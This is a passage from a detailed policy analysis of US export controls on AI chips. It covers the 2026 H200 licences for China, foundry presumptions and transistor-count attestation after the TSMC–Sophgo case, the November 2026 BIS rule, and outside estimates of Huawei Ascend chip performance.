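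BIS describes the 50% limit differently in two parts of the same document. In the preamble, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. That is a count of units. In the regulatory text, the limit applies to aggregate TPP, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. If *C* chips go to China and *U* chips have gone to American customers, the two versions are:

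- preamble: *C* ≤ ½ × *U*
- regulatory text: *C* × TPP of the chips for China ≤ ½ × *U* × TPP of the American chips

A limit on units and a limit on aggregate TPP allow the same number of chips if the chips sold to American customers and those sent to China have the same TPP. The limits differ if a company can count two versions of a chip as one product. Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million standard H200s to American customers and wants to send the slower H200 NVL to China. A limit on units allows 500,000 cards, while a limit on aggregate TPP allows about 592,000. If the Americans had bought the slower cards and China wanted the standard chips, the TPP limit would allow only about 422,000. Covington reads the regulation as comparing identical chips, which would remove the difference. In any case, the regulatory text is the binding part.

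Other gaps in the wording could matter more. The preamble refers to all shipments of the product to China, whereas Covington describes the limit as applying to chips exported "under the license". If BIS measured each licence separately, ten licences could allow exports of five times the American total. BIS surely didn't intend that, but the regulatory text doesn't expressly rule it out. The American total also runs from the product's launch to the date of the application, so it includes chips that their owners have since scrapped, and it grows as long as American sales continue.

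Outsiders can't check the limit, because Nvidia does not publish how many of each chip it ships to American customers. Saif Khan, a former technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips like the H200 into China, about as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company has (The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*). His estimate implies that American customers had received about four million. An agreed limit would require each state to open its manufacturers' sales records to the other, a much larger concession than letting someone test a chip.

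### From approval to delivery

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licence records. They cover applications by Nvidia, AMD and a smaller seller from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. The companies asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 of them, a little over a quarter.

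Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it had requested, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approval for all of theirs. Tencent's total was 150,000, with 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received approval for 75,000 from Nvidia and about as many from AMD, and the ride-hailing company Didi for 75,000 from AMD. The repeated figure suggests that BIS allowed each buyer at most 75,000 chips from each manufacturer. The January rule contains no such ceiling, so if BIS did apply one, the published limits were again only part of the policy.

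The committee also noted that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application (RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026)). The exporters may have believed this each time, but a rating that never varies doesn't help BIS tell one buyer from another.

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who heads BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The same day, the press reported that the telecoms company ZTE had also been cleared to buy H200s (Ferreira, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, 2026).

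By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which in January had reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. In August it began to approve some imports case by case, so each sale needed individual permission from both governments. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were being held there pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

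Nvidia's sales figures point to a much smaller trade. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed data-center sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, and Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. Such sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which adds perhaps 30,000 more. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong as sales, or the Reuters figure is too high.

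On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, in a scandal over personal relationships that drew attention to Nvidia's business in China. The board reinstated him on 23 November. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the halt was meant to reassure regulators. Beijing's import limits alone would have been a sufficient commercial reason for it.

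### The argument over the sales

The administration argues that selling China good but older chips serves American interests. When the rule appeared, Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that such sales discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. The conditions on American supply are meant to keep Chinese buyers from taking chips that American companies need. Nvidia called the policy a "thoughtful balance".

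Members of both parties in Congress disagreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that progress in AI depends on "aggregate computing power – not theoretical per-chip efficiency", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. In the same letter, he disputed the premise that Huawei was catching up, saying that its recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies and that its next one would probably be worse.

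The Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks cited the Export Control Reform Act, under which the US is supposed to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications" (Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*). This is awkward for BIS, because the Justice Department was prosecuting people over the kind of chip that another part of the government had decided to license.

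On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). The bill won by this margin even though it challenged a Republican president's policy.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said the licence records raised doubts about "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). He noted that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. His figure is correct, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together had approval for 272,000.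 But the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, after the approvals. (It had listed them briefly in February and then withdrawn the list.) Tencent, which accounts for 17% of the chips, was the only one of the four on the list when its applications arrived, and BIS still has to explain those approvals. The Commerce Department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which added significant security requirements (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

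The events of 2026 count against Sacks's argument more than against his critics'. He expected American chips to weaken China's drive to make its own. Instead, Beijing limited imports to protect that drive, and Chinese companies that wanted H200s had to leave most of them in Hong Kong. The critics mainly feared a large increase in China's computing power. That has not happened so far either, but China's import limits and Nvidia's halt probably did more to prevent it than any condition in the BIS rule. If Beijing let the stored chips in, much of the increase could follow quickly, and the laboratory certificates would not affect it.

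Chinese companies commented on the proposed terms through Nvidia. In closed-door testimony on 2 December 2026, Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter told members of Congress that early in the year the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. They sent edits, and at Kessler's request Teter presented their position on a call with US agencies. The Straits Times, which reported the committee's summary of his testimony in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), could not establish whether the department adopted any of the changes.

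Consulting the people who must carry out a condition is sensible, and an agreed rating would require it. But here the seller relayed the messages, Congress learned of them months later, and the Chinese side consisted of companies that wanted the chips. The Chinese government is not known to have taken part, although it could stop the sales and largely did.

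## When the chip designer's own declaration cannot be trusted

Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. A foundry such as TSMC prints the designer's circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into dies. The dies often go to a separate packaging firm, which mounts one or more of them, sometimes with memory, in a finished part. The foundry mainly sees the pattern it prints, and usually relies on the designer to say how fast the chip will run. Self-classification therefore worked only if the designer told the foundry the truth.

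### The dies made for Sophgo

Sophgo is a Beijing chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made large numbers of 7-nanometre dies for Sophgo. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo.

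Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since 2020, when the US extended its export controls to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology.

Neither TSMC nor Sophgo is known to have published what Sophgo said about the chip's speed or its buyer. If TSMC had known the dies were for Huawei, it would have needed a licence whatever their performance. After the October 2023 rule took effect, an accurate score should have stopped the order even if Sophgo wanted the chips for itself, because the finished 910B scores above 4,800 on commonly reported figures. So for the later orders, Sophgo probably understated the performance or TSMC failed to work it out. The earlier orders are less clear, since the 2022 rule covered only chips with very fast links.

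Moolenaar, the congressman who had challenged the H200 sales, wrote in a letter that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies this way (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters he estimated the number at nearly three million.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more. Tweakers' *Reuters*, a Dutch summary of the report, cites an analyst who thought TSMC should have seen that the risk of the chips reaching a company like Huawei was too high. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. The department is not known to have announced a charge or a settlement since.

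The size of the possible fine is at least consistent with Heim's estimate. The legal maximum is twice the value of the sales. The department imposed that maximum in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over about $126 million of shipments (Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*). A maximum fine of $1 billion would therefore imply at least $500 million of dies, or about $170 each for three million, which is a plausible price for a large 7-nanometre die.

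The US government acted before the investigation ended. In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter requiring licences for certain AI chips at 7 nanometres and below bound for China. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, its list of foreign firms that need a licence for specified American goods. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes these listings as a companion to a much broader rule for foundries.

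### The presumption of January 2025

In its October 2023 rule, BIS had already told foundries to treat a chip as a "red flag" if it had high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The foundry had to investigate before shipping such a chip.

In January 2025 BIS explained why this had not been enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors reach the thresholds in 3A090. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have a packaging firm build it into something more powerful. Even if a foundry did its own packaging, its contract might bar it from analysing the customer's design file, and a chip's speed can be hard to work out from the file anyway.

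The new rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that wants to export a logic chip has to go through these steps:

1. It checks how the chip is made. The rule covers logic chips from the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and any others with non-planar transistors.
2. If the chip is covered, the company must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. The presumption therefore takes away the consumer exemption, and a phone processor starts in the same category as the H200.
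3. The company looks for one of three grounds for setting the presumption aside. The designer may be one that BIS has approved or authorized. If not, the foundry may package the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries in group D:5, and attest that its transistor count is below a limit. An approved packaging firm can give the same attestation for a chip that it packages.
4. If none of these applies, the company has to treat the chip as 3A090.a and get a licence wherever one is required.

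BIS kept self-classification for designers it trusts. A foundry can rely on an approved designer's own statement of TPP and performance density. The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Taiwan's MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block, which designs bitcoin-mining chips. The list of approved packagers has 24 companies, including TSMC and Samsung. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or group D:5 cannot join either list, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

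Authorized designers are a larger group that BIS has not vetted individually. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries in groups A:1 and A:5, and they cannot have a location or ultimate parent in Macau or group D:5. They must also give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry sends this to BIS every quarter, along with the names and quantities of the products it has sold them. It also fills in a questionnaire on each designer, with questions such as whether anybody appears to be overpaying or whether the final destination is a freight company.

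BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would keep it only if they applied for approval, and then for only 180 days. Days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026.

### Counting transistors instead of operations

A chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many multipliers it has and on its clock rate, which sets how often they work. Every multiplier needs transistors, and clock rates vary much less between chips than multiplier counts do, so a chip with few transistors can't have a very high TPP.

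The count is also much easier to check than the speed. BIS does not ask anybody to count individual transistors, but uses an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

The company then adds up the figures for the dies in the package. A foundry knows both inputs without the designer's help because it runs the process and prints the die.

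The approximation can be well above the real transistor count, since few designs fill the silicon as densely as the process allows. Nvidia says the A100 has 54.2 billion transistors. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million per square millimetre, according to published estimates, so the approximation for the A100's 826 square millimetres is about 75 billion, which is 39% too high. However, a designer can't lower the approximation by lying about a chip's circuits.

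For a foundry's or packager's attestation to work, the count must be below 30 billion. At 7 nanometres, that allows about 330 square millimetres of silicon. BIS planned to raise the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary processors gain transistors every year. (The preamble gives no figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year.)

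The amount of arithmetic that a designer gets from each transistor varies widely, however. The table uses the manufacturers' own transistor counts and speeds.

| Chip | Transistors, billions | TPP | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 Max (laptop processor) | 57 | about 420 | 7 |
| Nvidia A100 | 54.2 | 4,992 | 92 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 15,832 | 198 |
| Groq's first AI chip | 26.8 | 6,000 | 224 |

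The count misjudges the chip from Groq, an American designer. Groq advertises 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

750 × 8 = 6,000 TPP

That puts it in 3A090.a on score alone. Its die measures 725 square millimetres, but the factory used an older 14-nanometre process that fits only about 31 million transistors per square millimetre, so the approximated count is about 22 billion, well below the limit. (Groq's own count is higher, probably because much of the die is memory cells, which pack more tightly than other circuits.) If a Chinese company had ordered the same design in 2025, an approved packager could truthfully have attested to the count, and the presumption would no longer have applied. The chip would still have been in 3A090.a, because its score would have been the same, but perhaps nobody outside the design company would have known.

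The Groq chip has an unusual design with only about 230 megabytes of memory, so it is poorly suited to training large models. The H100's ratio is more worrying for BIS, because a designer who matched its 198 TPP per billion transistors would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach 4,800 TPP. BIS wrote that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is true of most chips, but the controls exist for the few designers who would aim just below the limit.

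The M1 Max shows the opposite error, since it has more transistors than the A100 but less than a tenth of the TPP. Apple is unaffected because it is an approved designer, but an unapproved designer of a similar laptop chip would need a licence wherever 3A090.a chips need one.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The January 2025 rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement. After BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, foundries could no longer be sure whether they needed a licence to send dies to an unapproved designer outside China. In August 2026 Moolenaar asked the government to confirm the requirement or restore it explicitly. According to his letter, foundries had generally complied anyway (Tom's Hardware).

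The November rule settled this question. According to Holland & Knight, it imposes a worldwide licence requirement on foundries and packagers when they transfer certain 3A090.a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized.

According to the same rule's preamble, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), designers located in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, can no longer overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorized. A company headquartered in China can't be either. So a Chinese designer that orders a 7-nanometre chip needs a licence even if the foundry, the packager and the designer all agree that the chip has 10 billion transistors.

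BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that try to use advanced factories in third countries. Its summary describes the affected designers as those in destinations that need a licence for AI chips, which could also include designers in the five newly added countries, such as Singapore.

Some chip designers from friendly countries can't become authorized. Holland & Knight points to Israel, which is in neither group A:1 nor A:5, so its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

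BIS had a reasonable case for closing the transistor route. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Reuters couldn't verify how the designers had obtained their chips. If they relied on transistor counts, those counts were probably true, and the chips may have been the kind of efficient design that a transistor count misses. But BIS also gave up a test that separated phone chips from AI chips fairly well. Xiaomi says its Xring O1 phone processor, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres. BIS's formula gives roughly 24 billion, so the chip could have passed in October but needed a licence by the end of November.

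### Reports of held shipments

TSMC told Reuters on 20 November that it was aware of the new regulations and would comply with them as applicable, and that it did not comment on market rumours. Everything else about its response comes from unnamed sources.

Two of them told Reuters that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained US licences. They had also seen guidance that generally limits Chinese designers to TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. These conditions seem stricter than the presumption, which does not normally cover 28-nanometre chips. TSMC may want to be extra cautious while the Commerce Department is still investigating its sales to Sophgo.

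The guidance also calls for closer checks of customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in the US, Europe or Japan. The Straits Times explains that TSMC could previously check the computing power and other characteristics of a Chinese customer's design to decide whether the design was outside the controls. TSMC can presumably still run this check, but it can no longer ship chips based on the result.

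The *Financial Times* reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they were pausing some deliveries while they applied for licences. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays the report and adds that neither company had answered a request for comment. The pauses covered some phone processors as well as AI chips. An industry insider expected the US to approve licences for phone chips, but thought the wait could cause significant manufacturing delays.

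The report named some of the foundries' customers but did not show which chips or phones the pause affected, and it described no general halt in supplies to China (Exame, 2026). Samsung makes chips for ByteDance and for Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, while TSMC makes processors used in Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones. Most phones from those three brands use processors designed by Qualcomm or MediaTek. Both companies are approved designers, so the new restriction should not apply to their chips. The effect on phones is probably confined to chips that Chinese companies design themselves.

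According to Nikkei Asia, TSMC also held several shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied with the rule. A source told the newspaper that the rule would delay shipments to many chip developers worldwide and hurt startups in Asia (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Nobody has published how many shipments were held or how long the delays lasted.

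### Cost and delay

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main American trade group for chip companies, made the most detailed objections in its comments on the January 2025 rule. It argued that the presumption covered a great many harmless chips, and asked for several exemptions.

One exemption was for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which the association called unlikely to be used for training AI. That is true of existing products, but a chip with 10 billion transistors and the H100's ratio of performance to transistors would score about 1,980 and have a performance density above 19, which is enough for 3A090.a. The association suggested that BIS could limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. Without these, such a chip would be much less useful for training large models.

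The association's request about prototypes is harder to fault. Several designers often share one wafer to test their circuits, and each gets a few hundred dies. It proposed an exception from the packaging requirement for up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared run. Even if all 600 dies were as powerful as an H100, they would total about 9.5 million TPP, less than the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million for data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS would only need to stop customers from placing repeated orders.

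The association also found a practical flaw in the packager's attestation. The foundry needs the attestation before shipping the die, but the packager can't examine a finished chip until the die has arrived. The packager can therefore attest only to the planned package, using technical details it must get from the foundry. The attestation still has some value, because a trusted packager will notice if the customer later changes the plan.

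The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These do nothing electrically and only help the factory keep the die's surface even. BIS's formula uses the die's area instead of an actual count, so a square millimetre of dummies adds as much as a square millimetre of multipliers. BIS could exclude the dummies only by asking designers how much of each die they take up, and the formula was meant to avoid relying on designers' declarations.

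BIS does not appear to have answered these comments one by one. It made its case on cost in the January 2025 rule itself, arguing that most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in Taiwan and allied countries, who could carry on without a licence, and that reporting through a few foundries would keep the burden small. It expected 375 more licence applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. The estimate covers paperwork, whereas the complaints in November 2026 were about finished chips waiting for a decision.

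The April 2026 extension is the closest thing to a reply on delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the extension would give companies more time to apply for approval and give the agency more time to process applications. It expected about 20 more approved designers as a result. By moving the date, BIS in effect conceded that its vetting could hold up trade. Seven months later, it narrowed the alternatives to vetting in its November rule, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

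### Who can know a chip's rating

Each party in the supply chain can establish a different part of what the rating requires:

| Party | Can establish for itself | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Speed at each precision, intended product | Very little |
| Foundry | Process, die area, number of dies made | Speed, and the final package if another firm does the packaging |
| Packager | Number and size of dies in the package, type of memory | Speed, final user |
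| Government | What its own tests or inspections find | Nearly everything else |

The designer knows the most about a chip's performance and has the strongest motive to misstate it. The foundry also has a motive, since a large order is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it has factories, American equipment and a reputation to lose. TSMC told shareholders in its annual report for 2024 that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the use and users of finished products. That is a fair reason for not knowing the final buyer, but a weaker excuse for not knowing the chip's performance, because a foundry that makes a very large 7-nanometre die for an AI company has good reason to ask more questions.

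TechInsights found the Sophgo dies by examining a finished Huawei product, and no party in the supply chain is known to have caught them on its own. This kind of check works even if the designer is dishonest, and it doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation. But it comes late, in this case after millions of dies had left the factory, and only the foundry's production records can show how many such chips exist.

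Two rival states could use part of this approach. An inspector with a sample chip can open the package, measure the dies and identify the process under an electron microscope. Those measurements give a transistor count without relying on the designer's word, and both sides could repeat them. The count would work best as a first screen, with a limit far below 30 billion. A manufacturer whose chip exceeded the limit could then open the design to inspection to show that its TPP was low. Many laptop and phone chips would need that second step, and companies would resist exposing their designs to a rival's inspectors.

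Under the November 2026 approach, BIS decides whether a designer can rely on evidence about its chips by where the designer is based and who owns it. This would not carry over to an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would distrust the other's designers, so neither would accept a rule that ignored evidence from its own companies.

A foundry in a third country also gives Washington a source of information it lacks inside China. TSMC has to cooperate with BIS because it depends on American equipment and customers. But Huawei now gets most of its AI dies from SMIC, a Chinese foundry that has been on the Entity List since 2020 and sends no quarterly reports to BIS.

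## Huawei's Ascend chips: one state rates the other's hardware

Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, sold under the name Ascend. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that using these chips could break American law. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Unlike Nvidia, Huawei has no reason to help BIS classify its chips, so BIS had to rate a rival state's hardware without the designer's cooperation.

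### How BIS reached chips made in China

General Prohibition 10 is a provision of the export regulations that works rather like a law against handling stolen goods. It forbids people to buy, sell, finance, transport, service or use an item covered by the regulations if they know that somebody has broken the rules, or is about to, in connection with it. BIS applied it to the Ascend chips in four steps:

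1. The chips meet the performance thresholds in 3A090.
2. Their designer probably used American software, or their factory probably used equipment based on American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, the chips are then subject to US law wherever the factory is.
3. Somebody therefore probably needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back. Huawei is also on the Entity List in a category that can trigger a licence requirement just because it takes part.
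4. Unless those licences exist, the chips probably involve a violation, and anyone who handles one takes a legal risk.

The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that these chips had needed a licence. A company that had read the guidance could hardly claim ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to all persons and companies in the United States and abroad. The law firm Crowell describes it as a presumption that dealing in the chips violates the prohibition.

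A buyer can rebut the presumption by confirming with the supplier that the US authorized both transfers. Huawei is unlikely to have these licences and even less likely to discuss them with a customer.

The argument is strongest for chips that contain the dies TSMC made for Sophgo, since TSMC plainly uses American technology. For dies made by SMIC, BIS claims authority over a delivery from one Chinese company to another inside China. The claim follows from the text of the regulations, but Beijing does not accept that American regulations can apply to such deliveries.

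BIS gave no performance figures for any of the three chips, and it probably had few for the 910D. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in late April that Huawei expected its first samples of that chip in late May at the earliest, so BIS listed the 910D before Huawei could have tested one. Huawei's later public roadmaps don't include the chip.

### A softer press release and a counter-threat

BIS first announced the guidance in stronger terms than its text supports. According to The Japan Times, the original press release described using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation of US export controls. Within days, BIS replaced it with *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which refers only to alerting industry to "the risks" of using Chinese advanced chips.

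The change mattered more for diplomacy than for law. A presumption can't establish that every use of a chip is a violation, because the owner of a particular chip might have a licence. BIS left the guidance in place, and the new wording matches it.

It did not satisfy Beijing. The two governments had just agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, which lowered the American rate on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. Fortune (2025) reports that on 19 May China accused Washington of undermining that agreement. Two days later, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025), China's Commerce Ministry objected that the US was using "so-called presumed violations" as a pretext for a global ban on Chinese chips.

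The ministry also threatened legal consequences for anyone who carried out the American measures or helped to, saying they risked violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang (2025), *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, in the state newspaper China Daily). That law, passed in 2021, gives Beijing broad discretion to penalize companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China (Export Compliance Daily (2025), *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*).

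A multinational company could therefore face an American penalty for using an Ascend chip and a Chinese one for refusing to. The Chinese penalty is easier to avoid, because a company that buys Nvidia's chips can say that it prefers their software, and Beijing would struggle to prove that the real reason was the American guidance. The risk is greater for a company that cancels an existing Ascend order or writes the American rule into its contracts.

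Press accounts of the Chinese statements show no dispute about how fast the chips are. The ministry objected to the presumption, the reach of the ban and the harm to Chinese companies. It could have contested the rating by publishing figures that put the 910B outside 3A090, but such figures would have been hard to believe.

### Still in force, not known to have led to a penalty

BIS is not known to have withdrawn the guidance, and the softened press release was still on its website in September 2026. The guidance depends on the foreign direct product rule, which still applies worldwide. BIS promised to update its list of chips but doesn't appear to have added any. The list is only illustrative, so newer Chinese chips that meet the thresholds are covered anyway.

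BIS is not known to have penalized anyone for using an Ascend chip. The guidance has had little visible effect inside China. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its customers include companies that American investigators can't easily reach.

The effect abroad is harder to judge. In the week after the announcement, a Malaysian deputy minister said her country would deploy Ascend chips on a national scale. The government retracted the remarks, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips there (Fortune). The timing suggests the American warning made a difference, but Huawei had few chips to export anyway. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2026 that the company could not meet demand in China and supplied only limited volumes to some countries (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips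 supply*).

China has shown that it will follow this kind of threat with an order. On 2 May 2026 the Commerce Ministry forbade people and companies in China to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes this as the first order under China's 2021 blocking rules. The ministry is not known to have issued such an order for chips.

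Cloud services could make the dispute harder to avoid. On 30 November 2026 Huawei opened a computing service based on its new Ascend 950 to customers outside China (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). A customer in Riyadh or Jakarta can now run a model on Huawei's chips without buying one. General Prohibition 10 covers "use", which could plausibly include rental, but BIS did not mention cloud services in the guidance, and for years it advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules. An American case against a foreign customer who rented an Ascend 950 would test both that advice and the reach of the prohibition.

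### Estimating a score from the outside

To calculate TPP for a chip without a reliable datasheet, an outsider needs to know how many multiply-accumulates each core does per clock cycle, how many cores are active, and how fast the clock runs.

Huawei published the first of these itself when it described the original Ascend 910 at an engineering conference in 2019. That chip had 32 cores, each of which did 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle at 16 bits. The chip's peak speed was 256 trillion operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,096. The later 910B appears to use the same basic matrix unit.

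A die photograph or the chip's own software can reveal the number of cores. In June 2025 engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company, published a paper on a large system built from 910Cs. They wrote that each 910C contains two dies with 24 matrix cores each, and that each die reaches about 376 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Those figures imply a clock rate of about 1.91 gigahertz:

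24 × 4,096 × 2 × 1.91 billion ≈ 376 trillion operations per second

376 × 16 = 6,016 TPP per die

That is a believable clock rate for a 7-nanometre chip. If Huawei had claimed twice the speed from the same cores, the implied clock rate would have been close to 4 gigahertz, and outsiders would have had good reason to doubt the claim.

The table gives the main published figures. The densities assume a die area of about 666 square millimetres for the 910B, the size usually reported, and twice that for the 910C.

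| Chip and origin of the figure | Dense 16-bit operations, trillions per second | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, slowest version reported | 280 | 4,480 | 6.7 |
| 910B, version with 20 cores | 313 | 5,008 | 7.5 |
| 910B, figure most often quoted | 320 | 5,120 | 7.7 |
| 910B, version with 24 cores | 376 | 6,016 | 9.0 |
| 910C, Huawei and SiliconFlow paper | 752 | 12,032 | 9.0 |
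| 910C, SemiAnalysis estimate | 780 | 12,480 | 9.4 |
| 910C, Huawei roadmap of September 2025 | 800 | 12,800 | 9.6 |

The 910B's range is wide mainly because Huawei sells several versions under one name. The ratio of 313 to 376 is almost exactly 20 to 24, as it would be if Huawei had disabled four of 24 cores and kept the same clock rate. The 910C's range, 752 to 800, is only about 6%, and both figures come from Huawei. The company may have rounded 752 up to 800 for a slide or raised the clock rate.

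This uncertainty doesn't change the chip's category. The slowest 910B scores below 4,800, but its performance density is above 5.92, so it still falls under 3A090.a. A die of that size would have to score below about 3,940 to fall outside 3A090.a, which is 12% less than the lowest published figure. BIS could have included this calculation in its guidance without revealing secrets.

Die area is useful for calculating density but gives a poor estimate of speed. The 910B's die is 46% larger than the 2019 chip's but has fewer cores. Scaling up the old chip's score by area gives about 5,980, which is only coincidentally close to the fastest version's score, since the gain came from the clock rate.

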